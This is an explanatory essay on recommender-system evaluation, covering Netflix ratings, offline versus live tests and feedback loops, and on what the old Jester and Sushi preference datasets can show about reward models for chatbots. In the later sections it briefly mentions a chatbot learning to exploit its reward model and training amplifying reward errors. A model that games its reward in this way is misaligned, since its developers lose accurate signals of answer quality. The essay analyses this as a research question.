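Netflix launched streaming in 2007, while the contest was running. DVD customers chose films days or weeks before watching them, and chose carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Netflix couldn't see what happened after a disc arrived, so a star rating was its main evidence that anyone had watched it. Streaming customers want something to watch immediately and can try several titles in one evening, and Netflix can see which ones they finish.

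Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe the new task as showing a member something she wants to play before she loses interest, typically after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing and 10 to 20 titles. By 2015, the homepage had about 40 rows with up to 75 videos in each, and separate algorithms chose the videos, the rows and the order of the rows. The predicted star rating had become one of the details Netflix could display beside a title, along with the cast, awards and synopsis.

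In 2017, Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members misunderstood what their stars did on Netflix, because a star rating on shopping and review sites contributes to a public average. When the company tested thumbs, members gave three times as many ratings. Netflix also replaced the predicted stars beside each title with a percentage match, but kept using members' old star ratings to make suggestions.

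More ratings don't necessarily mean better information about each film. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish a film someone liked from her favourite film of the year. A thumbs-down also means something different from one star, because Netflix takes it to mean that a member doesn't want to watch the title, whether or not she has seen it.

### Why a more accurate predictor can make a worse list

RMSE counts errors on all films equally, but a recommender shows people only the films at the top of its list. Suppose a service can recommend only one of four films. The table shows the rating a viewer would give each film and two predictors' estimates of that rating.

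| Film | Her rating | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| C | 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| D | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| RMSE | | 0.41 | 0.94 |

Predictor 1 has less than half the error of Predictor 2, but it recommends film B. Predictor 2 recommends film A, her favourite. Its large errors are on films C and D, which the service wouldn't show her anyway.

*Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010), which Koren wrote with Cremonesi and Turrin, argues that RMSE doesn't suit many commercial systems well, because they show a few recommendations and no predicted ratings. The paper proposes scoring the recommended list directly, with precision and recall. Suppose a researcher hides five films that a viewer liked, and two of them appear in a method's list of ten. Recall is 40%, because the list includes two of the five hidden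 films, and precision is 20%, because two of the ten listed films were hits. These measures still count the other eight films as misses, although the viewer may not have seen them yet.

A second problem is that a predicted rating describes how much someone would enjoy a film if she watched it. It doesn't say whether she would choose to watch it. Amatriain and Basilico found that ranking by predicted rating alone can recommend titles that are too niche or unfamiliar, and leave out titles that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. They suggest combining the predicted rating with popularity. Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, gives the simplest version as a formula:

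score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

A program learns the two weights from what members played in the past. The constant b is the same for every title, so it doesn't affect the order. If the weights are 2 for popularity and 1 for predicted rating, and b is 0, a documentary with a popularity of 0.1 and a predicted rating of 4.6 scores 4.8. A comedy with a popularity of 0.9 and a predicted rating of 3.8 scores 5.6, so it comes first. Amatriain calls this formula a very basic starting point, and Netflix's ranking improved greatly when engineers added other information.

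Popularity also helped in a live A/B test that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe. Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tend to think one list is better because its titles, which include the original British series, seem more relevant. The other list, which gave more weight to popularity, did better in the test.

RMSE can still be useful for choosing films, since a more accurate predicted rating in the formula should usually improve the ranking. But how much the ranking improves depends on which films the errors affect and how much other things influence people's choices. *What recommenders recommend* (2015) notes that several studies had found domains in which the algorithm with the lowest RMSE didn't give the best business results.

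### When offline gains disappear

Netflix uses recorded data to choose which algorithms to test live. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give the example of 100 versions of a ranking algorithm that differ only in their settings. Engineers train each version on data up to two days ago, use it to rank the catalogue for a sample of members, and check how highly it ranked the videos those members have played since. Netflix then runs an A/B test on the best versions, typically comparing five to ten over two to six months.

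Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that the offline results don't predict the A/B results as well as they would like. The recorded plays came from members who were seeing the old algorithm's recommendations. If a new algorithm recommends very different titles, few members will have seen them, so few will have played them. The offline test therefore favours algorithms that resemble the old one, and a better algorithm can look worse.

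Better offline scores can also fail to produce better results. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that some large neural networks at Netflix had much better offline scores than the existing methods, but the gains sometimes disappeared in an A/B test, and in rare cases the new method did worse. One reason is that engineers train a model to predict something easy to record, such as plays or clicks, when their goal is to keep members satisfied in the long run. A simple model that predicts plays may also satisfy members reasonably well, but a more powerful model can predict plays more accurately and satisfy members less.

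These accounts come from people with access to the results of many A/B tests, but they don't include the number of methods that won offline and then failed in those tests. We therefore know that offline scores didn't always predict A/B test results at Netflix, but not how often they failed to. Netflix also had an advantage over a researcher with a public dataset, because it tested its methods offline on recent data from the same service.

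Settling the question requires live tests, which can need very large groups. Netflix needs roughly two million members in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the share of members who stay, when about half of them do. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that online tests remain largely out of reach for academic researchers, who still rely mainly on offline evaluation.

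### When offline scores predict live results

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, found offline scores that did track live results at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one model to predict which products a customer would click on and which they would order, with a setting that controlled the relative weight of clicks and orders. They tested five values of this setting, randomly assigned a fifth of the shop's users to each, and recorded about 26.5 million displays over two weeks in 2024.

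Their main offline score was recall at 20, the share of clicked products that the model had ranked in its top 20. A 1% increase in recall went with a 0.9% increase in the rate at which people clicked on recommendations, but also with a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Together, these figures imply about 0.7% more orders per display, a smaller gain than the click rate alone would suggest. A researcher who looked only at orders per click would have chosen the wrong setting for total sales.

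Wilm and Normann also devised an offline score for orders, which is the share of clicked products in the model's top 20 that customers then ordered. This score predicted the share of clicks that led to orders in the live service, and the score multiplied by recall predicted units sold.

The shop assigned people at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that the five settings affected customers differently. It is weaker evidence that these particular scores caused the difference, because a single setting changed everything at once and any score that rose steadily with it would have appeared to predict the results. The study also compared only five versions of one model, and two unrelated algorithms with the same recall might produce very different sales.

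*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026) uses a random utility model in which a title's value to a Netflix member depends on her taste, what she has been watching, and whether Netflix recommended it. The researchers fitted this model to viewing records and used it to simulate other recommenders. They estimated that replacing Netflix's current system with matrix factorisation would reduce engagement by 4%, while switching to a list based on popularity would reduce it by 12%.

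If the current system's engagement is 100, matrix factorisation would therefore reach 96 and popularity 88, so matrix factorisation would provide two thirds of the current system's advantage over popularity. This supports the contest's focus on personal taste and suggests that the method Netflix adopted in its early years was a good choice. But the study measured viewing, so it doesn't show how well a system trained only on star ratings would do.

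The 4% and 12% come from simulations, but the researchers checked their model against a real experiment in which Netflix had randomly changed recommendations. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* explains that such changes show which titles people switch to when the homepage offers them something different. If a model predicts these switches correctly, its predictions about a whole new recommender are more believable, although replacing the recommender is a much larger change than any in the experiment.

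Researchers are also trying to improve offline tests. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares tests on sparse data with tests of the same models on denser data. Their agreement depended strongly on the dataset and the test's design, and the paper suggests that differences between models may be due to the design as much as to the models' quality. Agreement between two offline tests wouldn't prove that either predicts live results.

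*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) proposes asking a language model to choose between two lists on a user's behalf, based on the items that user liked before. This would let researchers compare lists that no one has seen. The paper presents the method as a better way to choose candidates for a live test, not as a replacement for one.

### What a fixed dataset can't contain

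The Netflix Prize data record ratings but not which films Netflix recommended, so it is impossible to tell how much of a film's popularity came from the recommendations. Suppose two films are equally good, and 10% of the people shown either one will play it. In the first week, a service happens to show film A to 600 people and film B to 400, so A gets 60 plays and B gets 40. Because A has more plays, the service shows only A the next week, to 1,000 people, and A gets another 100 plays. A now has 160 plays and B still has 40.

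A method trained on these totals would learn that A is four times as popular as B. A record of what people were shown would correct the mistake, because A and B were each played in 10% of their showings (160 of 1,600 for A and 40 of 400 for B). Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix has a strong feedback loop of this kind, and that most of its models in 2015 didn't account for it.

Steck and colleagues describe two ways to weaken the loop, neither of which is possible with an old file of ratings. Netflix can add some randomness to its recommendations, so that it learns about titles it would otherwise rarely show. This may make the recommendations slightly worse for a while, but Netflix found the approach very effective in live tests. It can also train its models on videos that members found through search, since members often search for things the service hasn't recommended.

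Recommendations may also change what people like. If a service shows a woman mostly thrillers for a year, she will probably watch more thrillers, but no one could tell from her viewing history whether she has come to prefer them or just picked from what she was shown. Koren found that Netflix subscribers and the films they rated became better matched after early 2004, which is ambiguous in the same way. To test whether recommendations change tastes, a service could randomly give similar people different recommendations for a year, then ask all of them to rate the same new films.

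Film suppliers can also respond to a recommender. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that personalised recommendations spread viewing over many more titles, making the catalogue effectively about four times as large by one measure. That makes it more worthwhile to produce or license films for small audiences. A recommender that rewarded clicks could instead encourage studios to choose misleading titles and pictures. The contest's list of films stays the same whichever method a researcher tests on it.

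An ordinary A/B test would also miss much of this. Both groups of members choose from the same catalogue, so the test can't show what studios would make if everyone had the new recommender. Viewing can also rise because of novelty rather than better recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that existing members who get a new algorithm may watch more at first just because it shows them titles they hadn't noticed before. Netflix therefore prefers to test on new members, even though there are fewer of them.

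Public ratings also lack much of the information that a modern recommender uses. Netflix says its recommender uses the time of day, the device and how long a member watched a title, but the contest data give only a rating and its date. The missing information can change which method performs best. Steck and colleagues found that well-tuned simple methods were competitive with deep neural networks when both used only records of who watched what. The neural networks produced large gains once engineers added other kinds of information. A test on the contest data could therefore have led Netflix to reject a method that later improved its service.

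### Ratings, viewing and satisfaction

A person's ratings, viewing choices and later satisfaction are different kinds of evidence of what they want. Someone may give five stars to a documentary about a famine and three to a sitcom, then choose the sitcom almost every evening. They may also stay up late to finish a series and regret it the next day.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead | In the Netflix Prize data? |
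|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How much someone says they liked a film | People don't always choose the films they rate highest | Yes |
| Viewing | What someone played and for how long | Choices depend on what the service shows, and long series take more hours | No |
| Later satisfaction | Whether someone is still glad they watched | It is hard to measure, and people keep subscriptions for many reasons | No |

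Even viewing is hard to count fairly. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt compare a film of 90 to 120 minutes with a series of 60 one-hour episodes. If Netflix counts hours, one recommendation of the series can earn 30 to 40 times as much credit as one of the film. If it counts the different titles people play, it probably gives films too much credit. A shorter time before someone presses play is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the first suggestions were good or that the page had too little information for her to reject a poor one.

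Netflix's closest measure of long-term satisfaction is whether members keep their subscriptions. Members can cancel at any time, so staying is some evidence that they find the service worth the price. But only a few per cent leave each month, many of them because a payment failed, so even a good change to the recommendations may not visibly change that rate. Netflix therefore also measures viewing hours, which it found correlate strongly with staying.

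In Netflix's A/B tests, many new algorithms get members to watch more from the part of the page that changed but don't increase total viewing, sometimes because members just watch less from the other rows. Fewer algorithms increase total viewing, and fewer still measurably affect how many members stay.

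## What can the datasets show about AI systems trained on human feedback?

Netflix recommends titles from a catalogue, while a chatbot writes new answers. The chatbot's developer fits a reward model to people's judgments of some answers, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers have used the Jester and Sushi datasets to study parts of this process.

### Two sources of error in a reward model

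A reward model usually works in two steps. A language model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and a small final layer converts the list into a score. A more detailed representation lets the model distinguish more answers, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the added detail can also hurt reward learning.

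They start from the logarithmic penalty used to fit a Bradley-Terry model. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer would pay some penalty, because people disagree. A reward model pays more than this forecaster, and Dong and colleagues split the excess into two parts:

- The embedding loss comes from answers that the representation can't tell apart. The model has to give them the same score, even if most people prefer one of them.
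- The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of single scores can fit, however well the model tells the answers apart.

For a pair of answers, let p be the share of people who prefer the first, p̃ the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model, and q the model's prediction. Then:

excess penalty = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra penalty for predicting the second probability when the first is true.

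The paper's example is a cycle of three answers, in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has odds of 2 to 1 and so log-odds of log 2, or 0.69. A's score would therefore have to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's. The three differences must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, but the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08, so no scores can fit all three preferences.

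Suppose also that each answer has two yes-or-no features. A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. A and C look identical in a representation that records only the first feature. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so an answer that could be either one beats B half the time on average.

| Representation | Answers it can't tell apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
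|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | A and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | None | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

These figures are for the best possible scores and for comparisons of two different answers. In both cases, the model can do no better than predict 50% for every pair. The more detailed representation moves the error from one column to the other without changing the total.

### What the joke and sushi curves can test

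Dong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Jester, the sushi rankings and MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations. They compared people's joke ratings to get pairwise preferences, and used the sushi rankings to calculate the probability that one kind is preferred to another for each pair. They represented the jokes, sushi and chatbot answers using two ready-made text encoders, language models that turn text into lists of numbers. They then varied how many dimensions of the representations they kept, grouped items whose representations looked the same, and fitted one score per group.

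As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Similar patterns appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The two opposite trends are weak evidence about people, because the definitions largely guarantee them. The agreement cost is zero when all items look the same, and the embedding loss is zero when all items look different. For any preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the agreement cost must be higher at the end than at the start, even if the preferences contain no cycle. For example, if 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, there is an agreement cost even though the majority's order is consistent.

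A lowest total in the middle would be more interesting, but the tradeoff itself would not easily explain it. A reward model with a detailed representation can copy a coarser model's scores by giving equal scores to items the coarser model can't tell apart, so its best possible total can't be higher. The paper's theorem limits the allowed scores in a way that can rule out such copying, but the paper's description of the fitting procedure mentions no such limits. If the total rose with more detail, the procedure may have stopped before it found the best scores. For DPO, the researchers kept the chatbot fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so those scores may not have been the best available.

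In practice, extra detail can make predictions worse because a model learns accidental patterns that don't hold for new answers. The researchers calculated the errors on the full datasets, so their curves don't measure this effect.

The Sushi dataset is a particularly small test of a claim about text representations. Set A has only ten kinds of sushi, and once the encoder distinguishes all ten, adding dimensions changes nothing. An encoder may place "tuna roll" near "cucumber roll" because the names are similar, although many people like one far more than the other. Because thousands of people ranked all ten kinds, a researcher can give each its own score without a text representation, whereas a reward model needs one to score answers that nobody has judged.

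Jester allows a better test, since its jokes are texts of different lengths and styles. A researcher could fit scores to 80 jokes, predict preferences among the other 20 from their text, and see whether the error on those 20 eventually rises as the representation becomes more detailed. A hundred jokes is still a small sample, but the result wouldn't follow from the definitions.

### Can a language model predict how people rate a joke?

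*SimBench* uses Jester to test whether a language model can predict the distribution of a group's answers. Jester's 136 jokes are one of 20 sets of questions, alongside opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests. The instructions describe Jester as a Berkeley joke recommender and the model as one of its users. Each question gives the text of a joke and five possible ratings of how funny it is: 7 to 10, 3 to 6, −2 to 2, −5 to −3, and −10 to −6. Models trained to follow instructions have to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each rating.

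The score depends on the total variation distance, which is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real ones. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than giving every option the same percentage scores 0. This invented joke shows how a model can score below 0:

| Rating | People | Equal shares | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 10% | 20% | 0% |
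| 3 to 6 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| −2 to 2 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| −5 to −3 | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| −10 to −6 | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Distance from people | | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If predicting equal shares is also off by 0.20 on the average joke, the model's score is 100 × (1 − 0.30 / 0.20), or −50. The model correctly predicts that some people will dislike the joke but greatly underestimates how many enjoy it.

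The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across the whole benchmark. On Jester, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that gave each answer an equal share. The models also did badly on tests of manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, and the paper suggests that training them to behave well may stop them from imitating unusual or objectionable views.

Disagreement among Jester's users may contribute to the large errors on that dataset. In 13 pairs of models, *SimBench* compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version trained to follow instructions. This training improved scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, but made predictions worse where they disagreed most. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because errors were still larger on Jester than on any of the other 19 datasets in a statistical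 analysis that accounted for disagreement and differences between models. Predictions for Jester were about 0.11 further from people's answers than those for Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in Africa.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The prompt doesn't tell the model how old the ratings are, so it may score lower where opinions have changed. The test also combines everyone's ratings of each joke, so it doesn't use Jester's main advantage, which is that each person rated many jokes. A model could predict the spread of opinion on each joke perfectly without knowing which jokes appeal to the same people.

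### Have language models already seen the answers?

A language model may have been trained on a public dataset, so it could recall the hidden answers instead of predicting them. This risk applies to tests like *SimBench*, but not to a Bradley-Terry model that a researcher fits from scratch.

The best evidence of memorisation concerns MovieLens-1M, a MovieLens dataset with about a million ratings. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites an earlier study that found that models from OpenAI and Meta's LLaMA family had memorised the dataset, and warns that this undermines tests based on it. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) gives memorisation rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for the largest LLaMA-3.1 model. *GLoSS* (2025) gives 5.82% for a much smaller LLaMA-3.1 model.

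*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found almost no memorisation using a different test. It showed models all but the last film in a MovieLens user's history and asked them to name the last one. Three models succeeded in 0.03%, 0.18% and 0.22% of cases. The dataset has nearly 4,000 films, so blind guessing would succeed about 0.03% of the time. None of the three models was GPT-4, and a model might recall some of the dataset without being able to complete a particular user's history. The low rates are therefore compatible with the high ones, and a memorisation rate means little without a description of the test.

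None of these studies tested whether models had memorised Jester, the sushi rankings or the Netflix ratings. *SimBench* argues that memorisation is unlikely to explain its results, because most of its sources are data files that ordinary web scraping can't easily read, and because a model would have to combine thousands of individual answers into percentages. The models' poor scores on Jester are also evidence that they hadn't memorised the percentages for its jokes.

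A language model could also predict many choices in the sushi data correctly without having memorised any respondent's ranking, because many papers report that fatty tuna is the favourite and cucumber roll the least popular. A researcher could check for this by asking people to rank kinds of sushi that aren't in the survey. If the model does much worse on the new rankings, its earlier score probably depended partly on what it had read about the dataset.

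### How judging a chatbot differs from ranking sushi

A chatbot can write endless different answers, and the best one depends on the prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a reward model has to generalise in three ways: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the people who gave feedback to everyone who will use the system. Researchers can use set A to test the last of these, by predicting new respondents' rankings, but not the first two, because every respondent ranked the same ten kinds of sushi and the data contain no prompts.

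A chatbot also tends to produce many versions of the same answer. This can change the scores of other answers, because Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their average chance of beating the others when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 68% prefer B to C. A wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average and B wins 56.5%, so A gets the higher score. If the chatbot adds a reworded copy of C and nobody's opinion of A or B changes, A's average rises to 58.3% but B's rises to 60.3%, so B gets the higher score.

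People who give feedback to AI systems also judge matters of fact. A diner can't be wrong about which sushi she likes best, but someone can prefer a medical answer that is false or dangerous. A model should usually respect both tastes when two people disagree about a joke, but if they disagree about a drug dose, one of them may have made a mistake. Jester and the sushi data record only tastes, so they can't test whether a model distinguishes these cases.

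AI companies often collect only a few judgments from each person, and a few comparisons can't show how strongly someone feels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the effects of this limit. Suppose people value answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two values, multiplied by 5, into the probability that they choose the answer they prefer. A person with a difference of 0.2 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with a difference of 1 chooses it 99% of the time. The second person cares five times as much, but her choices move the totals only about twice as far from 50%.

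Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, this loss of information affects every training method. With the multiplier of 5, any given method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average value for some populations. This is a worst case, so real chatbots don't necessarily lose 60% of their value to users.

Even one person's perfectly accurate comparisons can be misleading. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has to use one strategy for several questions. The table fills in their example with specific values:

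| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total but never comes first. A wins four of its six comparisons, while C wins three, so training on comparisons would favour A. A strategy like C might involve checking work carefully, which makes answers slightly worse on easy questions and much better on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people's numerical scores are needed as well as comparisons.

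### Training against the score

The reward model's score also changes which answers people see. Training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers but keeps it fairly close to its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(strength × score)

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and the reward model mistakenly scores the worse one 0.2 higher. After training, the chatbot gives the worse answer 55% of the time if the optimization strength is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 10. An error that barely affects the reward model's accuracy can therefore greatly change the chatbot's answers.

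Dong and colleagues simulated repeated training with invented data. In each round, they refitted the scores and then made high-scoring items more common, and the total error grew over the ten rounds. They also proved that the process can settle only when the reward model gives the same score to every answer the system still produces, so the scores can no longer help choose between those answers.

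Neither Jester nor the sushi survey could supply the feedback for such a loop, because nobody wrote new jokes or invented new sushi to earn a higher score. Researchers can use Jester to imitate one step of it, though. They can pick the joke with the highest predicted rating out of five, 20 or 80 for someone who rated them all, then check that person's actual rating. If the predicted rating keeps rising with the number of jokes but the actual rating doesn't, this method is selecting jokes that the model overrates.

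### The best case for and against the old datasets

The strongest reason to use the old datasets is that they link many judgments to each person. Many public datasets of feedback on AI answers can't be used to measure disagreement directly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments of each answer, and notes that in some datasets every person judges different answers. If one person likes one answer and another person dislikes a different one, nobody can tell whether they disagree. By contrast, in set A of the Sushi dataset, 5,000 people ranked the same items.

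The judgments also certainly came from people, since they were collected years before chatbots could fill in a survey. By contrast, PersonalLLM, one of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, uses several reward models in place of people. The models' scores often differ, but they may not differ in the ways people's judgments do.

The old datasets are therefore good for simple checks of claims about differing tastes. Gölz and colleagues' worst case leaves open how much a typical population loses when a method uses only comparisons. To study this, a researcher could fit Bradley-Terry scores to Jester comparisons, pick the joke with the highest score, and compare its average rating with that of the best-rated joke. To study the near-duplicate problem, a researcher could copy one kind of sushi in set A and check whether the scores of the others change order. Neither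 check needs a language model or new volunteers. A claim about all populations would be false if it didn't hold for the people who ranked the sushi.

The strongest objection is that these checks leave out the hardest parts of training a chatbot. A reward model has to score new text, distinguish false answers from unpopular ones, and stay accurate while a chatbot learns to exploit it. Success at ranking ten familiar kinds of sushi is little evidence that a model can do any of this. For example, the correlated probit that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proposed for reward models learns separate parameters for each item. That works for a fixed list, but a model of chatbot answers would have to predict those parameters from text it had never seen.

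The objection rules out using a Jester or sushi score to show that a reward model is ready for use, but it is a much weaker argument against using the data to find faults. If a method meant to learn individual tastes can't do so from 50 of a person's joke ratings, its designers should find out why before they try it on chatbot answers.

### New datasets that identify each rater

Researchers can now avoid some of these compromises. HelpSteer2, a dataset of people's scores for AI answers, originally included only the average of five annotators' scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that an update includes the individual scores. It also warns that merging people's judgments rewards a model as much for taking a firm position where people disagree as where they agree.

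Measuring disagreement requires several judgments of each answer, and learning a person's taste requires several judgments from that person. Two recent datasets differ greatly in how many of each they provide. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, which covers people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) collected judgments from trained annotators to test whether an AI system could imitate each of them. It used 700 conversations to study helpfulness and another 700 for harmlessness.

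| Dataset | People | Judgments per person | Old limits it removes | Old limits it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 26 conversations | Fixed list of items, one country or website | Not a random sample of the public, few judgments from many people |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | 21 for each task | 100 for each task | Fixed list of items, taste as the only standard | Not a random sample of the public, far too few people to represent one |

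Community Alignment asked people to judge by their own opinion. Annotators often have to apply a company's rules instead, and their answers then show how well they followed those rules. The instructions, which borrow from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, guide people to talk to the model about something related to their values. Disagreement is more likely to appear in these conversations than in requests for spelling corrections. But the participants were paid workers on a data-labelling platform, so they may differ from other people in their countries.

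A median of 26 conversations may be too few to learn much about a person. On Jester, 20 known ratings improved the equivalent pairwise accuracy by only about two percentage points over the average opinion. Conversations also cover different subjects, so a person's judgment of an answer about religion may not help predict their judgment of one about cooking.

The *PERSONAJUDGE* annotators each gave 100 judgments per task, as many as the most active users gave in the original Jester dataset. But each conversation has only three judgments on average, and a method that predicts an annotator's judgments from those of people with similar tastes has only 20 other annotators to draw on. The data are suited to testing whether a model can learn an annotator's habits from that person's past answers.

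Later models could still memorise either collection, because public data can end up in their training data. Both collections will also become outdated as chatbots improve and people expect more from them.

Combining the strengths of the two would be expensive. If 3,603 people each made 100 judgments at three minutes per judgment, they would work about 18,000 hours. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so pay alone would come to between $0.5 million and $1.6 million. Before raising that money, a researcher could test an idea about differing tastes on the sushi rankings, which are free to download.
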